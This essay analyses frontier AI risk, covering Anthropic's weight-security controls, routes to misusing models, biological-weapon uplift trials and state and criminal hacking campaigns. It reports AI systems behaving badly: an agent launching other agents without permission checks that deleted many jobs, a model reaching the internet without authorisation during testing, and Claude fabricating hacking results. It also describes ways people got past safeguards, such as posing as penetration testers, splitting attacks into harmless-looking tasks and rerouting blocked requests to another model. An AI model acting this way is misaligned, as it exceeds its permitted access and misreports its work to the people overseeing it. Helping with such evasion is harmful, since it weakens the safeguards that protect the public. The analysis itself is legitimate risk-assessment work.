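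Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on weight security. A security blogger's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarizes the main points. Anthropic describes its ASL-3 standard as protection against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It says the standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel chains of "zero-days", flaws that the software maker doesn't yet know about. It adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the bar for stopping such attackers.

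The admission is good evidence about Anthropic, which knows its own systems and gains nothing commercially by calling them vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about other developers, because Anthropic can't inspect their defences and its own failure looks more normal if they fail too. Outsiders may not have checked the claims. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, had the power to request an external review of the report but had not used it.

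The appendix lists ten controls. Several make it harder to use a stolen password:

- Staff need a physical security key and an authorised device.
- Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.
- The network rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations.

A second person must approve access to the weights. Computers run only software on an approved list. Anthropic divides its network into segments and restricts where cloud storage may be located. It also monitors centrally for unusual activity and limits egress bandwidth, the speed at which data can leave the environment that holds the weights.

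The bandwidth limit works because model weights are so large. If the weights take up two terabytes, an attacker who has found a way to send data out could copy them all in about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second. At one megabit a second he would need 185 days, which would give the monitoring team much longer to notice him. These speeds are only illustrations, because Anthropic has not published its limits. In 2025 Anthropic called its controls of this kind preliminary. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that an attacker would find it very hard to finish before someone detected him, even if he had otherwise broken deep into its systems.

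The same calculation shows why the limit does more against a crime syndicate than against a state. RAND's syndicate has several months for an operation, while a top intelligence service has years and may also know how to hide the traffic or bypass the limit, for instance by having someone carry out a storage device. Similarly, two-person approval stops one disgruntled employee, including some whom ASL-3 formally excludes from its scope, but an intelligence service that can recruit one employee may be able to recruit a second.

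Readers can't tell how well the controls work in practice. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify which six. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it leaves outsiders knowing that most of the controls have some limitation and not whether a competent criminal could exploit it.

Other parts of the Risk Report give some reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice a theft quickly. In one incident, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an open-ended task to an agent (an AI system that acts on its own) on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the incident because the jobs were gone. It has since added controls that would very likely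 have blocked the agents, but its monitoring of AI activity still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

thezvi raises a related case, in which a model had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions during testing and Anthropic found out only through a later review. Neither case involved the weights, and the systems that watch AI agents are separate from those that watch for thieves. Still, they make the absence of any detected theft slightly less reassuring.

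### Why protecting the weights is getting harder

Anthropic gives three reasons in the appendix why it expects the task to get harder. One is that it keeps adding computing power from different providers, whose security varies, so there are more places to attack. This also makes the dispute over cloud staff more important, because each new provider brings more people with access.

AI models are improving faster than defences, and attackers can use them too, which blurs the line between the classes. Under ASL-3, Anthropic undertakes to stop certain kinds of people, such as organised criminals, and this becomes harder as those people gain new skills. If a capable hacking model let a ten-person gang find and combine unknown flaws, Anthropic would still be committed to stopping the gang, even though the standard excludes the same methods when a state uses them. An assessor who judged a model's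 exposure to criminals in May 2025 would need to check what criminals had since learned to do before using the same figure in December 2026.

Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal a model to grow as it closes other ways of getting at the model's abilities. It is checking customers more closely, restricting their option to have no data retained, and making Claude's outputs less useful for training other models. Each step makes it harder to use Claude without safeguards by other means, which makes theft more attractive. An assessor who lowers the estimated exposure through one route may therefore need to raise the estimate for another.

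### The December 2026 reviews

Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current on 2 December. Two days later, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the newspaper also called the companies' systems highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's, and described possible misuse as potentially catastrophic.

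Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that experts called for stronger safeguards, more government oversight and more investment. There is a case for involving governments, because a company can't match the resources of a top intelligence service on its own.

Anthropic replied that RAND had no access to its internal systems. This may not undermine the rating, because EconoTimes credits RAND with writing the standard, which other reviewers can apply. It would be a serious objection if RAND had produced the rating from outside. The reply also doesn't rebut the warning about states, since Anthropic had conceded in August that it could not stop their most sophisticated attacks.

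The more important words in the account are "at or just below". A company at SL3 can probably keep out crime syndicates, but one just below it has missed the level designed to do that. An assessor can then rely only on SL2, which RAND designed to stop a single professional working for a few weeks. Mehta's version is less favourable and places both companies below SL3. The shortfall may be a few missing controls or a serious weakness, and a rating on a five-point scale can't show which.

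In the weapons example, raising the states' exposure from 0.8 to 1 would add 0.000025 successful attacks a year, while raising the small groups' exposure from 0.02 to 0.1 would add 0.008, about 300 times as many. Few terrorist cells have the hacking skills of a criminal syndicate, but they could buy a stolen model from one. For this kind of weapon, uncertainty about ordinary criminals therefore affects the estimate more than uncertainty about the Chinese hackers in the headlines.

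Anthropic had already announced a six-week delay in its work on a new frontier model so that it could develop new protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Johnson describes the aim as better safeguards against unauthorised hacking, which need not mean better protection for the weights. Six weeks would in any case be very little time to build defences against a state.

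### Access without theft

Weaker attackers could still gain access to the model even if its weights were perfectly protected. Two incidents in the August report involved contractors at outside companies that Anthropic pays to collect human feedback on its models.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. According to ai.rud.is, the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks before Anthropic found out. This is probably the episode involving the Discord group described earlier, although press reports emphasised a lucky guess about the model's location. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached the weights or customer data.

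The other incident lasted much longer and involved far more people. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers, to block help with biological weapons. These classifiers are an important part of ASL-3's deployment protection. Anthropic first deployed models with them in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on the contractors' conversations until April 2026.

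About 50,000 contractors took part in roughly 133 million exchanges during those eleven months. Only the companies that hired them had vetted them. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so no warning reached Anthropic's reviewers. After discovering the gap, Anthropic corrected an earlier weapons risk rating and used another AI model to search the conversations it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the search flagged 62 conversations, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

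Anthropic also argued that a would-be weapon maker would need sustained help over weeks, not just a handful of exchanges. That is plausible, but these contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, or roughly eight a day for eleven months. The search of the transcripts is more reassuring, as is the fact that most contractors were presumably working on tasks that someone else had set.

Righetti's figures for science and engineering graduates with AI help, applied to 50,000 people, give a rough estimate of 0.0003 attempted attacks a year by the contractors, or one in 3,000 years. The estimate treats the contractors as a random sample of graduates, but someone who knew about the missing filters could have applied for the job.

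Ordinary customers could also try to "jailbreak" the model by wording requests so that its safeguards fail. ASL-3 concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous questions, and doesn't aim to stop narrower ones. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected people to find new jailbreaks. The issue became more important with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only because of its hacking abilities. According to ai.rud.is, the generally available Claude Fable 5 has the same weights but broader blocking classifiers. If so, for most people the classifiers separate the public model from the restricted one, and a thief who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5.

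An assessor can combine the routes in the same way as theft and onward spread. As an invented example, suppose a lone actor has a 0.001 chance of getting the model by stealing the weights, a 0.01 chance through a contractor's access and a 0.05 chance through a jailbreak. If the routes are independent, his exposure is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.06. Almost none of that comes from theft, so better security for the weights would barely reduce it.

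However, some routes give more useful access than others. A jailbreak may work for some questions and fail for others, so it should raise an attacker's chance of success less than stolen weights would. Access through Anthropic's systems can also leave a record, and the company can end that access. The contractors had Mythos Preview for two weeks, about 4 per cent of a year, but someone who had copied its weights could still be running the model in December.

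## Biological weapons: lone actors, terrorist groups and state programmes

The weapons example used invented figures in which states were likely to hold a stolen model but very unlikely to attack with it. Anthropic judged the same question for its own models in its Risk Reports of February and August 2026. It splits the danger from chemical and biological weapons into two threats with different attackers. In the first, individuals or small groups with basic technical training make a known kind of weapon. In the second, a better-resourced team that includes experts designs a new weapon that could do far more damage than Covid-19. Anthropic gives priority to agents that could start a pandemic. It thinks chemical attackers would need many separate attacks to do comparable harm, which would give the authorities chances to catch them.

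| Threat | Expected attackers | February rating | August rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Individuals and small groups with basic training | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Novel weapons | Moderately resourced teams, including secret state programmes | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In February Anthropic gave a higher rating to attackers designing new weapons, the rarer kind, than to those using known ones. Its classifiers targeted known weapons and did not cover everything a designer of new weapons might ask, partly because that would also block useful medical research. The rating for new weapons was still low, and it therefore depended on the model's limited abilities.

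### Eight routes to lasting help

Anthropic expects that making a known biological weapon takes months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or longer. It therefore asks how such a person could get reliable help for that long, and in February it listed eight ways to do so.

| Route | Anthropic's view in February |
|---|---|
| 1. A publicly known jailbreak that works across the whole subject | The likeliest route, but such jailbreaks are rare |
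| 2. A jailbreak that the attacker finds himself | Plausible, but most jailbreaks make the answers worse |
| 3. A jailbreak that he gets from someone else | Unlikely |
| 4. An account that Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| 5. Theft of the weights for the attacker's own use | Very challenging for the majority of attackers |
| 6. Theft by someone who then makes an unprotected copy widely available | Unlikely |
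| 7. Redacted | Redacted |
| 8. A series of innocent-looking questions | Unlikely |

Anthropic has much more evidence about jailbreaks than about theft. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 of them try each month. It knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, although fixing the ones its testers found had taken longer than it hoped. For theft, it gives a short judgement on each route and an appendix on security.

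The assumption that attackers need lasting help is also open to question. thezvi argues that an attacker may be stuck on one particular step, so a single good answer could be enough. Anthropic says it has no confident view on this. If thezvi is right, brief access matters more than the list implies, and stealing the model has less of an advantage over a jailbreak that works for an afternoon.

The list also omitted the contractors whose conversations ran without classifiers, a route that was open when Anthropic published the list. After finding that gap, Anthropic corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that the company now thinks other similar gaps are more likely to exist.

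### Does "difficult for most attackers" support the rating?

In February Anthropic judged that stealing the weights would be "difficult for most attackers", but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. Whether the exclusion matters depends on who would use a stolen copy.

Leaving out states does little to weaken Anthropic's argument about theft for private use (route 5). A state that can steal the model can probably make a known weapon already, while a lone actor who needs the model's help can't steal it. thezvi objects that making a task much easier matters even to people who could manage it unaided. That is true of a state starting from nothing, but a programme that already has a weapon gains little from a second way to make it. Insiders are a bigger problem for the argument, because an employee with access to the weights could be a lone actor.

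For theft followed by wide release (route 6), the exclusion undermines the argument because the thief and the weapon-maker are different people. Most attackers would fail, but one successful thief is enough, and the most likely thieves are the ones Anthropic excluded. Anthropic adds that the thief would have to make the model generally available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. Anthropic might be able to shut down a website offering the stolen model as a service, but it couldn't recall a file that thousands of people had already downloaded.

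A state could also steal the model and pass it privately to one group. Neither of the two routes above covers this scenario, because the group hasn't stolen anything and nobody has released the model widely. This may be the scenario that Anthropic redacted.

To support the rating, Anthropic would have to estimate the chance that a state or an insider takes the weights, and then the chance that the copy reaches small groups. It would also need to define "low" numerically and estimate how soon the copy might reach those groups, because a late leak would add less risk.

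Outsiders can roughly check Anthropic's rating. In August the company also rated the risk from novel weapons low, and put the high end of its estimates for such a catastrophe at 0.2 per cent a year. Righetti's central estimates imply that AI available to everyone would add about 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone actor or tiny group. If 0.2 per cent is taken as the ceiling for "low", the added risk stays under it as long as the chance that small groups have the model is below about 24 per cent (0.2 ÷ 0.85). The earlier example, which assumed a one in ten chance of onward spread, put that chance at 9.8 per cent, so the risk would still count as low.

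At the pessimistic end of Righetti's ranges, AI adds nearly 12 points and the limit falls to about 1.7 per cent. The rating would then fail on the same assumptions. So "low" is defensible for known weapons, but the case for it depends more on how much models help beginners and how well a thief guards the copy than on how many attackers the security stops.

### How much models help beginners

For its most capable models, Anthropic's February report still relied on a planning trial from 2025. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the results. People using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent on average, and people with only the internet scored 25 per cent. The ratio between the two scores was 2.53, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic did not repeat the trial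 for Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was assessing.

An attacker with a written plan is still far from being able to carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot that found no benefit from Claude, but the pilot had only eight participants and used basic tasks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence but used a harmless stand-in. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, which ran without safety classifiers. Nobody taught them any methods or told them which materials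 to use.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the three core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members got through at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

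Results were very different for computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better still on their own, so the beginners were not using them to full effect. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

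Together, the trials suggest that models from mid-2025 helped beginners a great deal with knowledge but only modestly with laboratory work. Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, had imagined future AI raising the share of science graduates able to make a dangerous virus from 1 to 11 per cent. The trial found no increase close to that elevenfold rise. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of legitimate access to it, which a terrorist would first have to arrange.

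The models in both trials are several generations behind Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic now treats that model and several others as able to significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report cites a 1.42-fold uplift from a study of 2025 models, which matches the laboratory trial's result. That figure is a reasonable starting point for estimating the uplift from a model stolen in 2025, but a poor one for a model stolen today.

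Researchers also disagree about how much of an obstacle hands-on skill is. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this obstacle. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success shows that a determined amateur can sometimes teach himself such skills, but one bomb-maker's success is weak evidence of how often amateurs would succeed with viruses.

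### A chain of three steps

Anthropic argues that a catastrophe from a novel weapon would need three unlikely events: a well-resourced group tries to design such a weapon, the group succeeds, and someone releases the weapon, on purpose or by accident. According to thezvi, the August report gives a range for each event.

| Step | Anthropic's range |
|---|---|
| A given actor attempts to design such a weapon | 1–10% |
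| The attempt succeeds | 1–10% |
| The actor uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5–20% |

Multiplying the low ends gives one chance in 200,000 per decade for each actor, and multiplying the high ends gives one in 500. Anthropic's overall range is ten times higher at both ends, from one in 20,000 to one in 50, so Anthropic appears to have counted about ten possible actors.

thezvi thinks the ranges are too low. Three steps is a short chain, he points out, and Anthropic itself cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, which suggests that some actors have already taken the first step. Suppose that two of the ten are certain to make the attempt. The high end then rises from one in 50 to about one in 18 per decade, and the low end from one in 20,000 to about one in 960.

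An existing weapons programme need not be trying to make something worse than Covid-19, so assuming two certain attempts may be too high. But the result depends heavily on the first step, which intelligence agencies know far more about than an AI company does. The steps also affect each other, since a government would have more reason to try if it expected a model to make success likely.

These estimates cover the whole danger, including what would happen without AI. To find a model's contribution, an assessor would have to estimate how much the model raises the chance of success at the second step. If the model doubled that chance and changed nothing else, it would account for half of the total.

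### Ruling out help to a state programme

Security does little to change this rating, because Anthropic's security standard does not cover the most capable state attackers. In February the company recommended that a developer whose model could significantly help make novel weapons have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached that level by December. Anthropic argued that its models couldn't yet give enough help for the shortfall to matter.

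The February tests gave mixed results. Experts with doctorates used Claude to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic considered enough to be reassuring. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a test of creative biology where people with doctorates scored 0.14, and it crossed the upper warning threshold on three of six computational tasks. Experts who questioned it about weapon design found that it sped up research but was poor at identifying which ideas were worth pursuing.

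Zhang, who compared developers' descriptions of attackers, reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs". In the Risk Report of the same month, Anthropic judged that the model was not yet good enough to give well-resourced actors substantial help. These statements are compatible because Anthropic can consider such help unlikely without being able to rule it out. The February rating is consistent with both, since it describes the risk as low but "with substantial uncertainty".

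By August Anthropic had replaced its February threshold, which covered models that could "significantly help" such attackers, with one that covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They may well have met the February one. One argument for the narrower wording is that almost any good research tool helps a weapons programme to some extent. But it also allows a model to give a state real help without triggering the call for SL4 security.

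A later outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below the new threshold. It criticises Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and for not disclosing any third-party check.

The review also faults an automated test in which the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50, while the human scientists it competed with had between two and ten times the resources. A state with a stolen copy could use as much computing power as it liked. Anthropic also considers it plausible that the state could train the model further to restore biological knowledge that the company had deliberately left out of the training data. The state's version may therefore be more capable than the one Anthropic tested.

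### State researchers already using Claude

Some state-linked scientists have used Claude without stealing anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons, most of them linked to a state. In one, a platform for life scientists evaded Anthropic's regional blocks. Claude's classifiers stopped a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work, intended for a military research institute, aimed to make a virus more transmissible. The platform's developers then programmed it to send such requests to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

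In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models limited him to two weak models, and Anthropic thinks the help he got was mostly clerical. Someone with a stolen copy of a stronger model could run it without those classifiers.

Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm. But in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the findings before publication, calls them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI.

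Anthropic's caution fits the evidence better. A review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even the scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The cases are therefore good evidence that states have the capacity and want the models, but only weak evidence of what they would do with a weapon.

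### Why states have rarely used biological weapons

States have built biological weapons far more often than they have used them. Japan spread disease in Chinese towns during the Second World War. No state is known to have carried out a mass-casualty biological attack since then, although several have had the means. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them.

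Fear of retaliation probably explains much of this restraint. A government has cities and armed forces that an enemy can strike, and the United States had warned Iraq of severe consequences. A contagious weapon would also endanger the attacker's own people. Japan's biological attacks in 1942 reportedly killed more than a thousand of its own soldiers, and a pandemic would be much harder to keep out of the attacker's own country.

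However, a country can retaliate only if it knows whom to blame. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of a virus that already circulates in nature would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. A government that expected to escape blame would worry less about retaliation, but it would still have as much reason to fear the disease itself.

The historical record is not enough to establish a precise attack rate. If state programmes since 1945 have run for a combined 150 years (a rough guess) without a mass-casualty attack, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit at 3 ÷ 150, or 2 per cent a year for each programme. The weapons example assumed 0.05 per cent. At 2 per cent, states would add 0.004 attacks a year, twice as many as the small groups. Both rates are consistent with the record, so the case for safely ignoring states depends more on their reasons for restraint than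 on the absence of past attacks.

Treaty compliance reports help in judging a state's capacity but hardly at all in judging its intent. Anthropic's evidence for secret programmes is the US State Department's 2025 compliance report. For several years the department has assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes, and it has raised concerns about China and Iran. Russia denies the charge. These are one government's judgements about its rivals, and the public versions include little of the evidence. Past intelligence has erred in both directions. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and in 2003 the United States went to war over Iraqi weapons that no longer existed.

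### Aum Shinrikyo and the rarity of terrorist attempts

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest example of a non-state group that wanted to kill large numbers of people and had the money to try. It had trained scientists and its own laboratories, and in the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with biological agents. Those attempts are not known to have killed anyone. The cult then turned to nerve gas, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands.

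The cult's failures with biological weapons, despite its money and determination, are less reassuring if its scientists lacked knowledge, because a capable model might have supplied some of it. A model would have helped less if the cause was erratic leadership and members working in haste and secrecy. Both causes probably played a part.

Aum also doesn't fit well into either of Anthropic's two threat categories. It had more money and skill than the individuals expected to make known weapons, and its leaders lacked a government's reasons for restraint. In 2000, Japanese police found that software companies linked to the cult had written programs for government agencies. A group like that might obtain a model's weights through a supplier even if it couldn't hack the developer.

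Such groups are very rare. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon made about 750 people ill by contaminating restaurant food, but nobody died. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Anthropic also describes terrorist use of chemical and biological weapons as rare, with limited casualties.

Biological attacks might be rare because few people want to carry them out or because few are able to. People who think an attack is impossible don't attempt it, so a model that made success realistic could also raise the number of attempts. With so few cases, nobody can tell how large that effect would be.

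### Harm without a government's decision to attack

Deterrence works on governments that are choosing whether to attack, so it doesn't prevent accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Many virologists suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. thezvi considers Anthropic's estimate of 5 to 20 per cent per decade much too low, particularly because of the risk of accidents.

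A stolen model could raise this risk if it led a state to do more dangerous research or to create more dangerous viruses. In the weapons example, suppose that having the model raised each state's annual chance of causing an accidental epidemic by one in 2,000. Together, the states would then add 0.002 accidental epidemics a year, the same as the number of attacks added by the small groups. Better advice on laboratory safety might offset some of this increase.

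Governments also don't fully control the people who work for them. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. If a government stole a model, a scientist like that might use it for his own purposes, and he would already have the training and equipment that most lone actors lack.

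Restraint may also break down when a regime is about to fall and has little left to lose. Iraqi officials told UN inspectors that commanders had had standing authority to launch biological and chemical warheads if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost their pay or jobs, and Western governments funded civilian work partly to stop them from selling their skills. A collapsing state could lose control of a copied model far more easily than of its scientists, because a thief can carry the model out on a few storage drives.

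Governments have good reasons not to give a biological weapon to an armed group they sponsor, since the group might use it at the wrong time or investigators might trace it back to them. They are less likely to be reluctant to share a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. A sponsor could help a group like that by giving it a stolen model, which would also give the group any biological knowledge the model contained.

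## Cyberattacks and codebreaking: where states already act

An assessor has almost no record for judging whether a state would use a stolen model in a biological attack, but states have a long record of hacking. Their intelligence services routinely break into foreign governments and companies, and RAND estimates that each top cyber power can run more than 100 standard operations a year. In the earlier cyber example, each state made only one attempt a year, and states still accounted for two thirds of the added attacks.

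States also have less to fear from being caught. A government that finds foreign spies in its networks usually responds with sanctions, expulsions or charges against officers it can't arrest. For sabotage, Halstead and Righetti started from a single case in 26 years, a destructive worm released by a top state. An assessor can therefore estimate the attempt rate for spying from experience, but still has to guess the rate for sabotage.

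### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques describes the group more cautiously as a "likely China nexus" actor.

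The group used accounts on Anthropic's own service, so it did not need stolen weights. It told Claude that it worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A human chose the target, and Claude then mapped the network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

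People mainly approved the important steps. In one sequence Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work overall. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check everything. Anthropic banned their accounts over the following ten days. If the group had stolen a copy of the model, it could have trained away the refusals and carried on for as long as it liked.

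### State, criminal and lone attackers in 2026

Anthropic published a wider set of cases in September 2026, covering misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the hacking cases involved very different attackers.

| Attacker | Aim | Scale | Main uses of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking group linked to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service | Spying on Ukraine and European governments | More than 20 organisations targeted | Phishing, sorting stolen data, rebuilding malware |
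| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates in Hunan | Espionage | About 50 organisations targeted | Searching for unknown software flaws, reconnaissance |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Money | About 200 organisations' data taken through one software provider | Finding exposed passwords, break-ins, bulk theft |
| Russian-speaking criminal operation | Money, and access to an unreleased Claude model | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Testing targets for flaws, stealing access keys |
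| One French-speaking hacktivist | Exposing political opponents | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Writing exploits, building a search engine for stolen personal data |

When a security product begins to detect a piece of malware, the attacker normally has to stop and write a new version. The Russian group automated this work by having AI agents check whether products had detected its tools, then alter and rebuild the tools until they went undetected. The group also copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and spent several days reverse-engineering the stolen software for a drone's vision system.

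The hacktivist's campaign is the most striking evidence about small attackers. For a month, the hacktivist, working alone, ran Claude on access keys that other customers had accidentally exposed. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, including some that showed people's political opinions.

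According to Anthropic, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. That is its analysts' judgement, and there was no comparison group, unlike in the biology trials. Anthropic also picked the cases because they were notable. But some details point to a large saving in labour. One intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

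The attacks mostly used familiar methods, relying on stolen passwords, phishing and outdated software. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Mythos or Fable models, so these attackers used weaker ones. Stealing Mythos would therefore add only the abilities they couldn't already get from other models. That gain may still be large, since companies restrict the models they consider most dangerous. For example, OpenAI initially limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

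The criminals who wanted an unreleased model also provide rare evidence about exposure. They tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed, although they did steal an AI vendor's keys to models already on the market. The Discord group had reached Mythos Preview in April through a contractor's access and a good guess. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they do show that some criminals are interested in restricted models.

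### How much a skilled service gains

Top services may gain little from a model on the hardest technical work, because they already employ excellent hackers. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that an OC5 actor can already write an elite exploit at 95 per cent, so a model could add at most five percentage points. Their figure for OC4 actors was 33 per cent, which leaves far more room for improvement. The argument that states already have this capability is therefore good for perhaps five services but poor for the rest.

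The opposing claim is that even a large service has few skilled people, which limits how many targets it can attack, and that models remove this limit. Suppose a service runs 100 operations a year and 30 succeed (the success rate is invented). If a model raises the success rate to 35 per cent, five more operations succeed. If the model doesn't change the success rate but does 80 per cent of the work, the same staff can run 500 operations, of which 150 succeed, 120 more than before.

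Even under the fairly pessimistic assumption that checking the model's false reports doubles the remaining human work, the staff could run 250 operations and would still gain 45 successes. An assessor who measures only how much a model improves an expert's success rate would miss nearly all of this gain, because it comes from attempting more operations.

Labour also limits what an intelligence service can do with stolen data. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that the cost of analysts has protected many people better than secrecy has, since information that could identify them is already for sale or in an agency's files. Anthropic gave models sets of simulated social media posts and asked them to link accounts belonging to the same person. A typical set was 37,000 words long, which would take an analyst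 two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview delivered its assessment in about 11 minutes.

States are already using AI to do intelligence work with fewer people. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit that shrank from many teams of analysts to one office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes he was working with the state intelligence service. Banning his account did not affect the finished system, which runs on local models.

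This effect has limits. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target. A service attacks its most valuable targets first, so the four hundredth extra target will usually be worth less than the first. More operations also give defenders more chances to discover the service's methods. On balance, the labour argument is stronger for broad spying, while the skills argument is strongest when a top service wants to get into one very well-defended system.

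### The same methods in every class

AI helps other attackers, as well as skilled state services, do more with the same labour. Anthropic says the methods it first saw in the 2025 Chinese campaign have since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Criminals need not have copied the Chinese group, because anyone can download PentAGI and similar frameworks, which direct AI agents through the stages of an attack. Anthropic concludes that state and non-state attackers now differ mainly in their goals, and no longer in their sophistication.

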